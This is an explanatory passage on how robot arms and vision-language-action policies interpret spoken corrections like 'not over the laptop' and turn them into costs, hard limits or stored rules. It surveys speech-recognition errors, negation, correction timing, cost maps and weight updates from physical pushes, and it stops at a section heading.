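# How robots learn lasting constraints from spoken human corrections

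## What must a robot work out from "not over the laptop"?

Learning from human corrections is an area of robotics that studies how a robot can change its behavior after a person objects to something it is doing. The person may push the robot, steer it with a joystick or speak. Speaking is easiest for the person because it takes no special equipment or practice, but it is harder for the robot, which has to turn a few words into a change in how it moves and, ideally, keep that change for next time.

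Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a table to the person who asked for it. An open laptop lies between them, and the arm is about to carry the cup straight over it. The person says, "Not over the laptop." *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar scene, in which an arm brings a coffee mug down from a cabinet to a table while a person sits nearby.

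"Not over the laptop" is a correction, which is something a person says about what the robot is doing or has just done in order to change its behavior. A task instruction such as "bring me the coffee" sets a goal, and the correction restricts how the robot may reach it. If the restriction still applies after the cup has reached the table, it is a constraint. The person was talking about one movement of one cup, but may well have meant the restriction to cover other movements and other objects too.

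A push on the arm can also be a correction. Conventional controllers treat it as a disturbance, so the arm gives way under the hand and returns to its planned path when released. Losey and colleagues argue that people often push on purpose, because the robot is doing the task wrongly, and that the robot should learn from it. A push has a direction and a size, which "not over the laptop" lacks, but it is imprecise. Someone who presses the cup down toward the table may tilt it by accident, and a robot that learns from every aspect of the push will then learn something about tilt that the person didn't mean to teach. Words can single out what matters, but Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues point out in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (2022) that they also bring ambiguity. The robot has to connect "laptop" and "over" to objects and positions it can measure.

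Nobody could have given the robot all such constraints beforehand. A floor plan shows where the walls are, but not which rugs their owner considers too expensive to drive over or where someone will spill coffee. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* that robots can learn of such things only once they are working in a particular place with a particular person. Losey and colleagues note that what people want also changes from task to task and even from day to day.

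### How a planner chooses a path

A planner is the part of a robot's software that picks a path. It compares possible paths by their cost, a number it tries to keep low. The cost depends on features, meaning measurable properties of the scene or the motion, such as the length of the path, the tilt of the cup or the distance from cup to laptop. A common form is a weighted sum:

cost(path) = w₁ · f₁(path) + w₂ · f₂(path) + … + wₙ · fₙ(path)

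Each f is the total of one feature along the path, and each w is a weight that sets how much that feature counts relative to the others. Losey and colleagues write the same sum as a reward, which is the cost with its sign flipped, so the planner tries to keep it high. Sharma and colleagues split the total into a task cost, such as the distance left to the goal, and a base cost that keeps the arm away from collisions and its joint limits. A spoken correction adds another cost to these.

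Suppose, for example, that the direct path to the person is 0.8 meters long, with 0.3 meters of it above the laptop, and the way around is 1.2 meters long. If the planner counts only length, with a weight of 1, the direct path has the lower cost, 0.8, and the arm takes it. After the correction, the planner also counts meters above the laptop, with a weight of 2. The cost of the direct path rises to 0.8 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.4, while the cost of the way around is still 1.2, so the arm goes around. The main attraction of changing the cost instead of the path itself is that the planner would find a different detour on its own if the laptop were somewhere else.

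All of this assumes that the planner has a feature for "above the laptop." A robot that measures only path length and cup tilt cannot represent the objection, however it adjusts its weights. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), by researchers at MIT and New York University, treats this as a separate problem. A feature list may lack something that matters to the person, include things that don't matter, or describe the right thing too narrowly.

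### Costs and hard limits

Now suppose someone puts a box on the table, and the way around grows to 1.6 meters. The path over the laptop still has a cost of 1.4, so the arm will carry the coffee over the laptop again. When a robot treats a constraint as a cost, other costs can always outweigh it. A larger weight makes this rarer, but for any fixed weight, a long enough detour will have a higher cost than the path over the laptop.

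A hard limit is a constraint the robot may not trade against anything else. *PlaCo* (2025), which describes a software framework for robot planning and control, makes the same distinction in optimization, where a solution must satisfy hard constraints exactly but can violate soft ones and incur a penalty. Under a hard limit, the robot rules out the path over the laptop before comparing the others. If the box blocks every other route, the arm has to stop, wait or ask.

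Robots often enforce hard limits outside the planner. Santos and colleagues define a failure set of robot states that count as violations, and place a safety filter between the planner and the motors. The filter passes the planned action through while the robot is safe and substitutes another when it is not. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents such a filter for a case almost identical to the coffee example. It stops an arm from moving a cup of water above a laptop but lets the arm carry a dry sponge there.

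The choice between a hard limit and a penalty matters most when the robot has misunderstood the person. A robot that treats a passing preference as a hard limit may never deliver the coffee. If it treats a firm prohibition as a modest penalty, it will comply until a detour would incur a larger one, then carry the coffee over the laptop without warning.

### Robots without a written cost

Many newer robots do not plan in this way. They use a vision-language-action policy, or VLA, a neural network that at each step takes in camera images, the robot's state and an instruction, and directly outputs the next short sequence of actions. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a current example, describing it as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA. Whatever such a network has learned about laptops and liquids is spread over its parameters. It has no written cost function in which an engineer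 could raise the weight on "meters above the laptop".

Adding the objection to the instruction may not work, because VLAs learn mostly from instructions that state what to do. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, give the example of a robot that is asked for any tool except the knife and hands over the knife. In their simulated tests, π0.5, a well-known VLA, succeeded on 2.60% of tasks with such negative instructions. After they inserted a few extra layers and trained only those, the rate rose to 88.45%. Training can evidently fix the problem, at least for the kinds of exclusion it covers. But the exclusion is part of the instruction for one task, so someone has to repeat it for the next.

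Other work leaves the network unchanged. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) searches for wordings of the instruction that bring out the desired behavior. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) turns one sentence about a failure into a short extra motion, such as moving a bit further down during the first half second, and adds it to whatever the VLA does. This rescued many grasps that had narrowly missed. But the extra motion isn't tied to laptops or any other object, and the paper states that the network learns nothing from it. The usual way to make a lasting change is still to collect new demonstrations and retrain the network.

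A hard limit is easier to attach to a learned policy than a cost term is, because a safety filter needs only the policy's proposed action. Brunke and colleagues ran their filter on top of learned policies in a real kitchen. But the robot must still work out from the sentence what the filter should forbid.

### What the sentence leaves open

"Not over the laptop" leaves at least six things unsaid, beginning with which object the person means. There may be two laptops on the table, one open and one shut under a pile of papers. Shorter corrections make the object even harder to identify. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that sets a glass of water beside a laptop, close to the edge of the table, and hears "Not there." The person may be worried about the laptop or about the edge. If somebody then moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the original spot is fine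 if the worry was the laptop, but still wrong if it was the edge.

The robot must also work out which features the correction concerns. "Over" describes a position, but the speaker is presumably worried about spilled coffee, which can also reach the laptop from the side. For a cup of water and a laptop, Brunke and colleagues ended up with three separate restrictions: the cup must not pass above the laptop, the robot must move cautiously near it, and the cup must not be tilted. A robot that attended only to the word "over" could still sweep a full cup past the edge of the keyboard at top speed.

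The robot must work out how strong the objection is. The person may want the arm to go around the laptop if that takes only a few more seconds, but would rather it pass over the laptop than have to wait for the table to clear before getting their coffee. Or the laptop might hold the only copy of a thesis, and the person may not want the arm to pass over it at all. The words are the same in both cases, and they contain no number that the robot could use as a weight or a safe distance.

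The robot must also work out which later situations the correction should apply to. The person might mean this laptop, any laptop, or everything electronic on the table, including a phone nobody mentioned. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* favors a broad reading, on the grounds that someone who wants water kept away from a laptop probably wants it kept away from electronic devices in general. That guess is reasonable for liquids but poor for sponges. According to Zhang and colleagues, too narrow a reading lets the robot repeat the mistake in a new scene, and too broad a reading rules out acceptable actions.

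People rarely say how long a constraint should last, so duration is easy to overlook. The constraint could end when the cup reaches the table, when the owner shuts the laptop and puts it away, or never. Some systems decide by the type of sentence. In the planner of Sharma and colleagues, "stay away from" an object becomes a permanent addition to the cost, while an order to pass through an intermediate point lapses once the arm reaches it. This is a sensible default, but a person who says "not over the laptop" may need the constraint only until they pack up and go home.

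Finally, the speaker may be wrong. Suppose the dark rectangle under the arm's path is a folder, and the laptop is at the other end of the table, where the detour would go. A robot that obeys will carry the coffee over the laptop to avoid the folder. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, observe that most work on spoken corrections assumes the correction is right, although people misremember where things are and name the wrong thing. Their system can accept a correction, reject it, go and check, or ask the speaker. In one run, a simulated user says a saltshaker is in a certain cabinet; the system opens the cabinet, finds a bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim. They tested this only in a text-based household simulation, with claims about where objects are, which is very different from a person speaking to a robot arm at a table. A preference is also harder to check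 than a location, because the robot can't tell by looking at the table whether the laptop's owner minds.

These uncertainties multiply. If object, feature, strength, reach and duration each had only two plausible answers, the sentence would fit 2⁵ = 32 different rules, before counting any doubt about the speaker. Real systems can face many more. The rule-learning part of the system by Zhang and colleagues starts with about 1,800 candidate rules for each site and must choose among them mostly from yes-or-no judgments given without reasons.

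### From a sentence to a lasting rule

A system that handles the whole problem must do six things. It interprets the sentence by finding the laptop in the camera image and deciding what "over" refers to. It represents the constraint in a form the robot can use, perhaps as a new term in the cost function or a forbidden region above the keyboard. It enforces the constraint while the arm is moving, through the planner or a safety filter. It generalizes by deciding whether the constraint also applies to the phone. It stores the rule in a correction memory, a collection of past corrections or rules drawn from them, so that the robot can start from it on the next day's delivery. Finally, it revises the rule when the person says that the laptop is closed now and the coffee may pass over it.

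The jobs need not come in this order, and many systems do only some of them. Santos and colleagues interpret, represent and enforce constraints, but each new sentence adds area to the failure set, and the update cannot remove any. Sharma and colleagues likewise add each spoken constraint to a list that the planner uses from then on. Both designs suit a person who keeps thinking of new things to protect, but they work less well once the person has shut the laptop and wants the robot to bring the coffee by the shortest route.

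## How does a robot hear a correction and tell a passing nudge from a lasting rule?

To act on "not over the laptop," the robot has to pick the words out of background noise, recognize that they are about its own movement, and find what they refer to. Separate programs often do these jobs in turn, so an early error affects every later step. If the speech recognizer drops "not," the later programs receive an order to carry the coffee over the laptop.

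### From sound to words

A speech recognizer turns audio into text. The mobile robot in *Pixel* (2026) locally runs a recognizer with 600 million parameters. Recognizers are usually judged by their word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. The rate can exceed 100% because recognizers sometimes add words nobody said.

In *Talking to Robots*, Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025) ran four widely used speech recognizers on eight sets of recordings. Average error rates were 6% to 11% for accented speakers, 18% to 24% for spontaneous speech and 19% to 31% for noisy recordings. Results were worst for children with a cleft lip and palate, where even the best recognizer had an error rate of 170%, mostly because it invented words, especially when the recording held a single word. This is a bad sign for robots, since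 people tend to give them short commands such as "Not there."

Speech recognizers make further errors in live use. *SigmaCollab* (2025) recorded people doing physical tasks with help from a live assistant. The assistant's recognizer had an average word error rate of 20.2%. If errors were independent from word to word, it would get all four words of "not over the laptop" right only about 41% of the time. The recognizer was very small, so a larger one would probably do better. The assistant also had trouble detecting when people were talking. The speech it missed plus the noise it mistook for speech equaled 12.4% of the total speaking time.

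Fixed commands work much better. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025), three people each gave a robot arm 30 spoken commands, and the system recognized and passed on 97.9% of them. The errors came in longer instructions. The system acts on a sentence only if it ends with the word "execute," and it halts at "stop" until it receives "okay." This suits a trained operator, but someone who sees coffee about to spill on their laptop may not remember to say "execute."

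Which words the recognizer misses also matters. *PAREDA* (2026) tested a small recognizer on research discussions among speakers with various accents. The recognizer made far fewer errors on grammatical words than on technical terms (7.6% against 45.8%), but it tended to leave out unstressed words such as articles and prepositions. If it drops "over" from "not over the laptop," the robot loses the spatial relation and receives "not the laptop," which could just as well mean that it shouldn't pick the laptop up.

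### Noticing that someone has objected

A robot that is already moving must also notice when a remark calls for a change. *ExpressMM* (2026) describes a general scheme in which the robot monitors its task, user and surroundings, and when a new command arrives, it stops or alters the affected action and updates its plan. The simplest trigger is a stop word. For *VITA-E* (2025), researchers trained a robot model to output a special halt signal by inserting "Stop!" at random points in recorded movements.

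*CIRRA* (2026) points out, however, that a robot interrupted at the wrong moment may drop what it is holding. The paper therefore sorts a humanoid robot's skills by whether the robot can stop them immediately, at the next safe point, or only once they are finished. For an arm tilting a full cup, the next safe point might be when the cup is upright again.

People also don't reliably speak to the robot when it goes wrong. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and programmed it to make occasional mistakes, such as leaving out the coffee capsule. The 49 participants visibly reacted to 42 of its 43 errors, but they spoke to the robot after only 14% of them and to each other after 51%. About half of the 732 sentences they spoke concerned the robot or its task. A robot that treated every sentence as a correction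 would therefore act on a lot of unrelated talk, but if it waited for people to address it, it would miss most of the errors they noticed. People might say more to a robot that answers, since this one took orders by touch screen and did not respond to conversation.

### When the person speaks

People took an average of 18.8 seconds to react to the coffee robot's errors, though the times varied widely. Even in two seconds, an arm moving at a quarter of a meter per second travels half a meter, more than the width of most laptops. If the robot links "not over the laptop" to its position when the sentence ends, the cup may already be on the other side. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) allow for this delay by saving the two seconds of data before each interruption along with the correction.

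The moment of an objection may also carry information of its own. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied this with 120 people and 3,585 corrections. The corrections were pushes on the arm, not remarks. The arm carried blocks of different shapes toward colored holes, sometimes the wrong ones, and participants could push it whenever they liked. From these data the researchers trained a model to predict when someone would step in, given the arm's path and the hole the block belonged in. They then ran the prediction backward with Bayes' rule:

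P(goal | time of correction, path) ∝ P(time of correction | goal, path)

If the arm is heading straight for the blue hole and someone pushes it early, blue is less likely to be the goal, because people seldom interrupt a robot that is doing the right thing. The researchers combined this estimate with one based on where the person gripped the arm and which way they first moved it. The combination located the goal better than either estimate alone, except when the correction came very late.

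Timing did not help with the more precise question of which final positions would count as success. Participants usually let go of the arm very close to the hole, so the release point already showed which positions they would accept. A spoken correction has no release point, so timing might help more there, but the study did not test speech. In earlier work, the same group found that people step in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seems more competent. An early objection may therefore reflect the person's expectations as much as the robot's mistake. Even perfect timing data would show only when something looked wrong to the person, not whether they would object to the same thing on another day.

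### What "that" and "there" refer to

Words such as "that" and "there" mean little without seeing the scene. Stiber and colleagues had to watch the video to understand many of the sentences they recorded, and a robot likewise needs to combine words and images. A person may also point, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is poorly equipped to use gestures.

Even a full description can fail if the person and the robot use different frames of reference. Kwon and colleagues sorted the failures of two VLAs on a simulated benchmark, and this kind was the most common, accounting for about half of the failed instructions. When an instruction mentioned "the middle bowl," it meant the middle of a row on the table, but the VLA went for the bowl in the middle of the camera image. *No, to the Right* (Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem with "rotate" and "tilt,"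 which some users meant from their own point of view and others from the robot's. If someone sitting across the table from the arm says "more to the left," the robot may move the cup toward the laptop.

A VLA may also give too little weight to the noun. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) replaced the noun in each instruction and checked whether the robot still completed the original task. Two well-known VLAs often did in three of the four task groups of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. They seem to have relied on the scene to choose the task. If so, correcting "the mug" to "the glass" might not change what the arm picks up.

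### Handling "not"

Vision-language models have had particular trouble with negation. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, January 2025) reported that such models often did no better than chance on a benchmark of 79,000 examples. *NegVQA* (2025) found significant weaknesses in 20 models, with performance falling and then rising as models grew larger. Object detectors have a related bias. Given a description that includes a negation, they tend to mark the thing it names, even when nothing in the image fits the whole description. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) introduced training that reduces this bias, but it still appears with complex phrases.

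Newer work shows that VLAs can learn to follow some negative instructions. The few extra layers that Li and colleagues added improved success in simulation and raised it from 12.4% to 88.8% on a real robot. They trained the layers by pairing each negative instruction with positive ones that would satisfy it. For example, they paired "Place any food except the chips on the plate" with the instructions for placing the hamburger and for placing the fries. This works well when the robot must choose among a few objects. Their benchmark covers excluded objects, properties and destinations, but "not over the laptop" excludes a route, and the arm could reach the same person by any number of other routes.

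A system with a separate planner can avoid much of the problem. To keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot has to find the laptop anyway, so a detector that ignores "not" does no harm at that stage. A language model can parse the sentence, send only "laptop" to the detector, and pass the prohibition to the planner. But if the language model drops the "not," the planner may treat the space above the laptop as a place to go.

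### Speakers who correct themselves

People also correct their own words, as in "not over the laptop, sorry, the tablet." *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (2025) tested the recognizer WhisperX on slips of the tongue and found that it was less accurate when speakers had gone back to correct a wrong word. Robots can also fail at the next stage, interpreting the instruction. In one example from *T-araVLN* (2025), a paper on agricultural robots, the instruction contained a command to rotate left, followed by a correction to right, but the baseline robot turned left. Adding a step that rewrote the instruction before the robot acted fixed the mistake.

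In *Do this instead*, Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues (2022) built a complete system for spoken corrections that change an earlier instruction. The system first checks for one of eleven phrases that often mark a fresh start, such as "no," "wait," "oops," "I mean" and "actually." It then checks whether the new sentence shares some of its structure with the speaker's previous one. This second check keeps "Wait for me to give you the block" from counting as a correction.

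Next the system fills in whatever the speaker left out. In the first of its two tasks, a mobile robot fetches a block from one of two desks. The person says, "Retrieve the block from the Alpha desk," and then, "Actually, use the Beta desk." The system has labeled every phrase with a type, so it knows that "the Beta desk" is a location. It searches backward from the most recent step for a location to replace:

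retrieveFrom(block, AlphaDesk) → retrieveFrom(block, BetaDesk)

The robot stops, turns and drives to the other desk.

In the second task, a robot arm packs meals, and a correction may come after the arm has changed something. In one demonstration, the arm has put a soda on the plate for meal number three when the operator switches the order to meal number one, which has no soda. The system compares the current state with the new goal, finds that on(plate, soda) conflicts with it, and gives the planner the intermediate goal not(on(plate, soda)). The arm takes the soda off and starts on the new meal.

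Undoing the old task first can also help a VLA. In *RoboThink* (2026), a trained policy that had already begun the wrong task completed the corrected one in 7% of attempts. When the robot first retraced its steps, success rose to 91%, because it returned to positions from which the policy could perform the new task. Neither approach helps with actions the robot cannot reverse, such as spilling coffee on a keyboard.

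Thierauf and colleagues demonstrated five scenarios on robots but gave no success rates. They also asked 30 people in an online survey to interpret written corrections, and compared their answers with the system's. The system received the text and a list of the objects. The two agreed on 997 of 1,080 decisions (92%). Agreement was lowest, at 79%, for relative movements such as "Move down" followed by "Move up instead," where it's unclear whether the robot should first return to where it started.

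The system misses corrections that contain none of the eleven phrases, and hints such as "maybe a different one." It can also replace a word without making other changes that the correction requires. For example, a robot told to use a hammer on a screw, and then "actually, use the screwdriver," might switch tools but still strike the screw instead of turning it. Speech recognition also made errors in the researchers' tests.

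The method would probably fail on "Not over the laptop" because the sentence has no marker phrase and there is no earlier instruction to repair, since the person never told the robot to go over the laptop.

This system decides how long a correction lasts mainly from the situation in which the person gives it. When the person is teaching the robot a new procedure, a correction alters the saved steps, and the robot uses the corrected version from then on. A correction during an ordinary task changes only the current goal. Thierauf and colleagues also cite related work in which a person says "When you pass me the knife" and then tells the robot to replace the forward movement with one toward the person. The word "when" means the change should apply every time.

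### Learning a rule and its words together

*Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2019) addresses a problem closer to learning a constraint. A simulated agent must stack ten colored blocks into a tower that obeys rules the agent doesn't know. Whenever it makes a mistake, a simulated teacher objects with a sentence such as "No, put red blocks on blue blocks." The agent also starts with no knowledge of color words and can measure only the amounts of red, green and blue light in each block's color.

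The sentence is ambiguous even for someone who knows the colors. It could mean either of two rules:

- Rule 1: every red block must sit on a blue block.
- Rule 2: every blue block must have a red block on it.

Rule 1 allows a yellow block on top of a blue one. Rule 2 forbids this but allows a red block on top of anything.

The agent settles the matter by reasoning about why the teacher objected. Suppose it has just placed one block on another and the teacher points at the tower, which means that these two blocks break the rule directly. If the teacher meant rule 1, the upper block must be red and the lower one not blue. If the teacher meant rule 2, the lower block must be blue and the upper one not red. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that the upper block is red, and q its estimate that the lower one is blue. If the two rules were equally likely beforehand, then

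P(rule 1) = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, the formula gives 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90. The upper block is red only if the teacher meant rule 1, so the probability that it is red also rises from 0.8 to 0.90. One correction has made the agent more confident about both the rule and the meaning of "red." If the agent knows nothing about either color, p and q are both 0.5 and the formula gives 0.5, so the agent can't tell from a first correction which rule the teacher meant. The teacher may also point at a block still on the table to indicate that it no longer has a legal place in the tower. The agent applies similar logic to that correction.

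The researchers tested the agent on four sets of rules, with 50 towers for each. It made fewer mistakes than an agent that used only the teacher's "no" and pointing, and its advantage was large when several rules shared a color word. It also learned rules that people can read. On the simplest problem, it learned exactly the one correct rule, while the agent without language learned 25 rules about unnamed colors.

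This teacher was never wrong and always used the same sentence pattern. Appelgren and Lascarides note that spoken stress would often have removed the ambiguity: "put RED blocks on blue blocks" suggests rule 1, and "put red blocks on BLUE blocks" suggests rule 2. A plain transcript doesn't record stress. Similarly, in the laptop example, "not OVER the laptop" suggests that going around it would be fine, whereas "not over the LAPTOP" suggests that the person cares less about the papers beside it.

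The agent kept what it learned from one tower to the next, so its rules were lasting constraints. But it never had to decide whether a correction should last, because the researchers built it to assume that every correction expressed a permanent rule.

### Corrections that leave no rule

Many systems for verbal corrections aim only to get the robot through its current task. In LILAC, a system by Cui and colleagues, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and uses language to change what the joystick does. After "tilt down a little bit," for example, pushing the joystick might tilt the gripper instead of moving it sideways. Each correction goes on top of a stack, and the person presses a button to remove it once the robot has dealt with it.

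Twelve people tried LILAC on tasks such as putting a book on a shelf with a few millimeters to spare. They completed more tasks with it than with a version that took only one instruction at the start, or with a robot that worked on its own. But LILAC interprets only the most recent sentence, so it cannot handle "undo that" or "no, the other way." It also matches each new sentence to the nearest one in its training data, so "not over the laptop" would become whichever movement command was closest, and a button press would remove it from the stack anyway.

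Shi and colleagues came closer to a lasting change. Their two-armed robot has a high-level policy that chooses short instructions, such as "pick up the sponge," and a low-level policy that carries them out. A person says "stop" into a microphone and then gives a correction, which temporarily replaces the high-level policy's instruction. On three long tasks, including packing objects into a plastic bag, live corrections raised success rates at individual stages by 15 to 50 percentage points.

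The researchers then trained the high-level policy on the recorded corrections. Without further help, the robot improved by 15 to 45 points and began to produce instructions like "open the gripper wider" on its own. The corrections had a lasting effect because they made the policy more likely to choose certain instructions when the camera images looked a certain way. But they did not create a constraint, since nothing in the policy stops the arm from doing something else, and no one can look up what the policy learned about laptops.

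The one-sentence method that Kwon and colleagues published in August 2026 adds a short movement to the VLA's actions. A person watches a video of a failed attempt and writes a correction such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds." A language model turns this into a direction (down), a size ("more," which means 50% to 80% of the largest step the controller allows) and a time window (second 1 to second 2).

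In simulation, this rescued 65 of 139 failed attempts on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. On a real arm whose base the researchers had moved, successes at picking up and placing familiar objects rose from 10 to 30 out of 30 in each of two tests, and with a new object from 2 to 24 out of 30. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed in all 30 attempts with or without a correction, because the robot had trouble with the sequence of steps, not with how far it moved.

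Another test shows that a correction can do harm when the robot doesn't need it. The researchers took a correction that had helped a simulated robot put a mug in a microwave and applied it to all 50 attempts at the task. It fixed 5 of the 9 attempts that would have failed but spoiled 8 of the 41 that would have succeeded, so the robot did worse overall.

### How much of the evidence comes from speech

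Two of the five correction systems, those of Thierauf and colleagues and Shi and colleagues, took real speech from people, though Thierauf's group switched to written text for its 30-person survey. Two others used text throughout. Appelgren and Lascarides used sentences from a simulated teacher, and Kwon and colleagues wrote their own. Cui and colleagues do not state whether their participants spoke or typed.

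Two other studies, the test of fixed commands with three speakers and the coffee robot study, recorded people talking around a working robot. The coffee robot did not act on what people said. Li and colleagues' results on negation come from written instructions that the robot received before it started.

None of these studies measured how often a misheard correction led a robot to make the wrong change, so the results on written corrections are best read as evidence of what a robot can do once it has the right words. Speech adds recognition errors, background talk and delay. Stress and tone of voice could also help, but the systems that work from a transcript discard them.

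### What a lasting rule would need

In all five systems, the designers decided in advance how long a correction would last. In LILAC it lasts until the person presses a button, in the block-tower work it is permanent, and in Thierauf and colleagues' system it depends on whether the person is teaching or giving an ordinary instruction. None of the systems uses the meaning of a sentence like "not over the laptop" to work out whether it is a nudge or a rule. The wording offers some clues. "A bit to the left" refers to the robot's current position and would make little sense tomorrow, while "when you pass me the knife" describes a situation that will come up again. "Not over the laptop" is less clear, so a robot might do best to ask.

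If the correction is a rule, the robot also needs to store the condition under which it applies. Kwon and colleagues' method would have to replace its time window with a description of the scene, so that the extra movement happens when the cup approaches a laptop and not at second 1 of every attempt. LILAC would have to keep the correction after the button press and attach it to an object. The robot of Shi and colleagues would need a separate check on its movements, since trained behavior can fail in an unfamiliar scene. The block-stacking agent already has stored rules and a planner that follows them, but it would need far more than two rule patterns and a way to measure whether one object is "over" another in a real room.

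For the coffee robot arm, the stored rule might read "while carrying an open cup of liquid, stay out of the space above a laptop," and the person would have some way to cancel it. The rule refers to the positions of objects rather than to a moment in one movement.

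## How does a sentence become a cost in the robot's planner?

A planner compares paths by their costs, so "not over the laptop" cannot affect its choice until another program turns the sentence into a cost. Some earlier systems matched each correction to a constraint that engineers had designed by hand. Sharma and colleagues instead trained a neural network to output a cost for every position on the table, given the sentence and a picture of the scene.

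### From a sentence to a map

The network receives a picture of the table from above, the position of the gripper and the sentence. It then fills in two grids that cover the same area as the picture. The cost map, C, holds a cost for each position. The mask, M, holds a 1 where that cost should count and a 0 where it should not. The system multiplies the grids position by position and adds the product to the task cost and base cost that the planner already uses:

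new cost(s) = task cost(s) + base cost(s) + C(s) × M(s)

Here s is a position. A similar map for speed handles corrections such as "go slower."

The mask also determines how long the correction lasts. For "go to the left of the bottle," the mask is 1 along a route to that spot and 0 elsewhere, and the system treats the correction as a temporary goal. If the arm already had a goal, the planner switches off the original task cost until the arm has nearly reached the new spot. For "stay away from the bottle," the mask is 1 everywhere. The system treats any correction with a mask like this as a constraint and adds the map to the planner's list of constraints. Sharma and colleagues call this permanent, but their published procedure starts with an empty list and runs until the task is done, so someone would have to save the list for the constraint to affect a later task.

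To train the network, the researchers generated 100 simulated scenes, each with two of four grocery items, and paired them with sentences built from templates. For goals, they took successful paths from a planner and made the cost fall steadily toward the end of each path. For "stay away," they used a formula:

C(s) = −(distance from s to the center of the object)

They then rescaled all costs to run from 0 to 255.

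With this formula, the cost keeps falling however far the arm moves from the laptop, so only the need to reach the goal keeps the cup from drifting to the far side of the table. The formula also treats every object as round. If a laptop measures 35 by 24 centimeters, its corners are about 21 centimeters from its center, the same distance as a point on the table 9 centimeters in front of the laptop. A cup above a corner and a cup at that point therefore get the same cost, though only the cup above the corner could drip on the laptop.

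The map has no height either, so it cannot distinguish passing above a laptop from passing beside it at the same spot. Every "stay away" example used the same formula, so the network had no examples showing that "keep well away" should be weighted more heavily than "try to keep away."

### How well the maps worked

The best-known results of Sharma and colleagues concern hints about where to go next, not lasting constraints. In simulation, the planner failed on 6.4% of problems because it got stuck where it had to move away from the goal to reach it. One spoken-style correction, supplied as text, fixed 81% of these failures, and a second raised the figure to 93%.

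The result closest to the laptop problem is a 95% success rate on "stay away" instructions. It is hard to know what this means for a cup of coffee, because a trial counted as a success when the robot ended within 20 pixels of its goal, and the paper does not report how much room the robot left around the object.

Goals given only in words, without coordinates, were harder for the planner. The system succeeded on 69% of these problems, or 58% without the mask. Long routes caused the most trouble. "Left of" an object worked 82% of the time on short paths but only 12% on long ones.

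The researchers also tested the system on a real arm. It handled 17 of 20 new phrasings, probably because part of the network had already learned from a large collection of images and captions. It did worse with new objects, succeeding with 4 of 10. Those four included a plate and a fork, and the failures included a banana, a pen and a book. The researchers did not try a laptop. When a scene contained two identical objects, the network drew a path to each because it could not identify which one the sentence referred to.

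On the real arm, the planner checked for collisions only with the table. The researchers relied on the cost from the sentence to keep the arm away from everything else, so a bad map could have sent it into a bottle.

General-purpose vision models can avoid the limits of the small training set. *RECAST* (2026) describes a navigation system for a four-legged robot in which a vision-language model names the objects and surfaces in view and scores how passable they are. Another model marks them in the image, and the system blurs the result so costs change gradually at the edges. A spoken constraint changes the scores directly. In *NavPatch* (2026), a vision-language model proposes changes to a robot's map, each with an object type, a phrase for finding the object and a confidence score. The system alters the map only after confirming the region. Both systems can name far more than four groceries,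 but they plan routes across the ground, not the path of a cup above a table.

### Learning a weight from a push

A cost map of this kind doesn't specify how much the laptop should matter compared with everything else. Researchers had already found a way to learn this from a person's pushes on the robot's arm. Losey and colleagues keep the weighted sum of features and change its weights after each push, as do Zhang and Dragan (2018) in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*.

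The robot first estimates the whole path the person had in mind, by bending its planned path toward where the person moved the arm. It then compares the total of each feature along the two paths:

new weight = old weight − β × (total on corrected path − total on planned path)

The number β sets how fast the robot learns. If the corrected path has less of something than the original, the robot infers that the person dislikes that thing and raises its cost.

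Suppose the coffee arm's direct path is again 0.8 meters long, with 0.3 meters of it over the laptop, but the detour is now 1.1 meters long. If w is the weight on each meter over the laptop, the direct path costs 0.8 + 0.3w and the detour costs 1.1, so the arm takes the detour only if w exceeds 1.

Suppose w starts at 0, β is 2, and the weight on length stays fixed. The person pushes the cup clear of the laptop, which cuts the meters traveled over it from 0.3 to 0. This raises w by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is still too low, so the arm heads over the laptop again. A second push raises w to 1.2, and the arm then goes around the laptop by itself.

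This works with real people, at least when the robot has few features to choose between. In one study by Losey and colleagues, ten participants corrected a robot arm on three tasks, including keeping a cup from passing over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned from their corrections than when it returned to its original plan. But the robot considered only path length and the one feature that mattered for the task, so it could not learn about the wrong feature. The researchers had also shown participants the path to aim for.

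With more features, a single push becomes ambiguous. Zhang and Dragan had 26 students teach an arm to keep a cup low, over the table and away from a laptop. Each student moved one point on the path, and the robot had to infer how the rest should change. It generally learned better when it spread the change smoothly along the path than when it moved that point alone. In cluttered simulations, however, spreading the change widely could also shift the path past other objects, so the robot changed weights unrelated to the correction.

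Losey and colleagues tried updating only the feature that a push had changed most. In a second study with twelve people, this helped when two features were wrong but gave mixed results when only one was. The robot still had to infer what the person meant from the push, and a word or two might have made that clear.

### Adding words to the push

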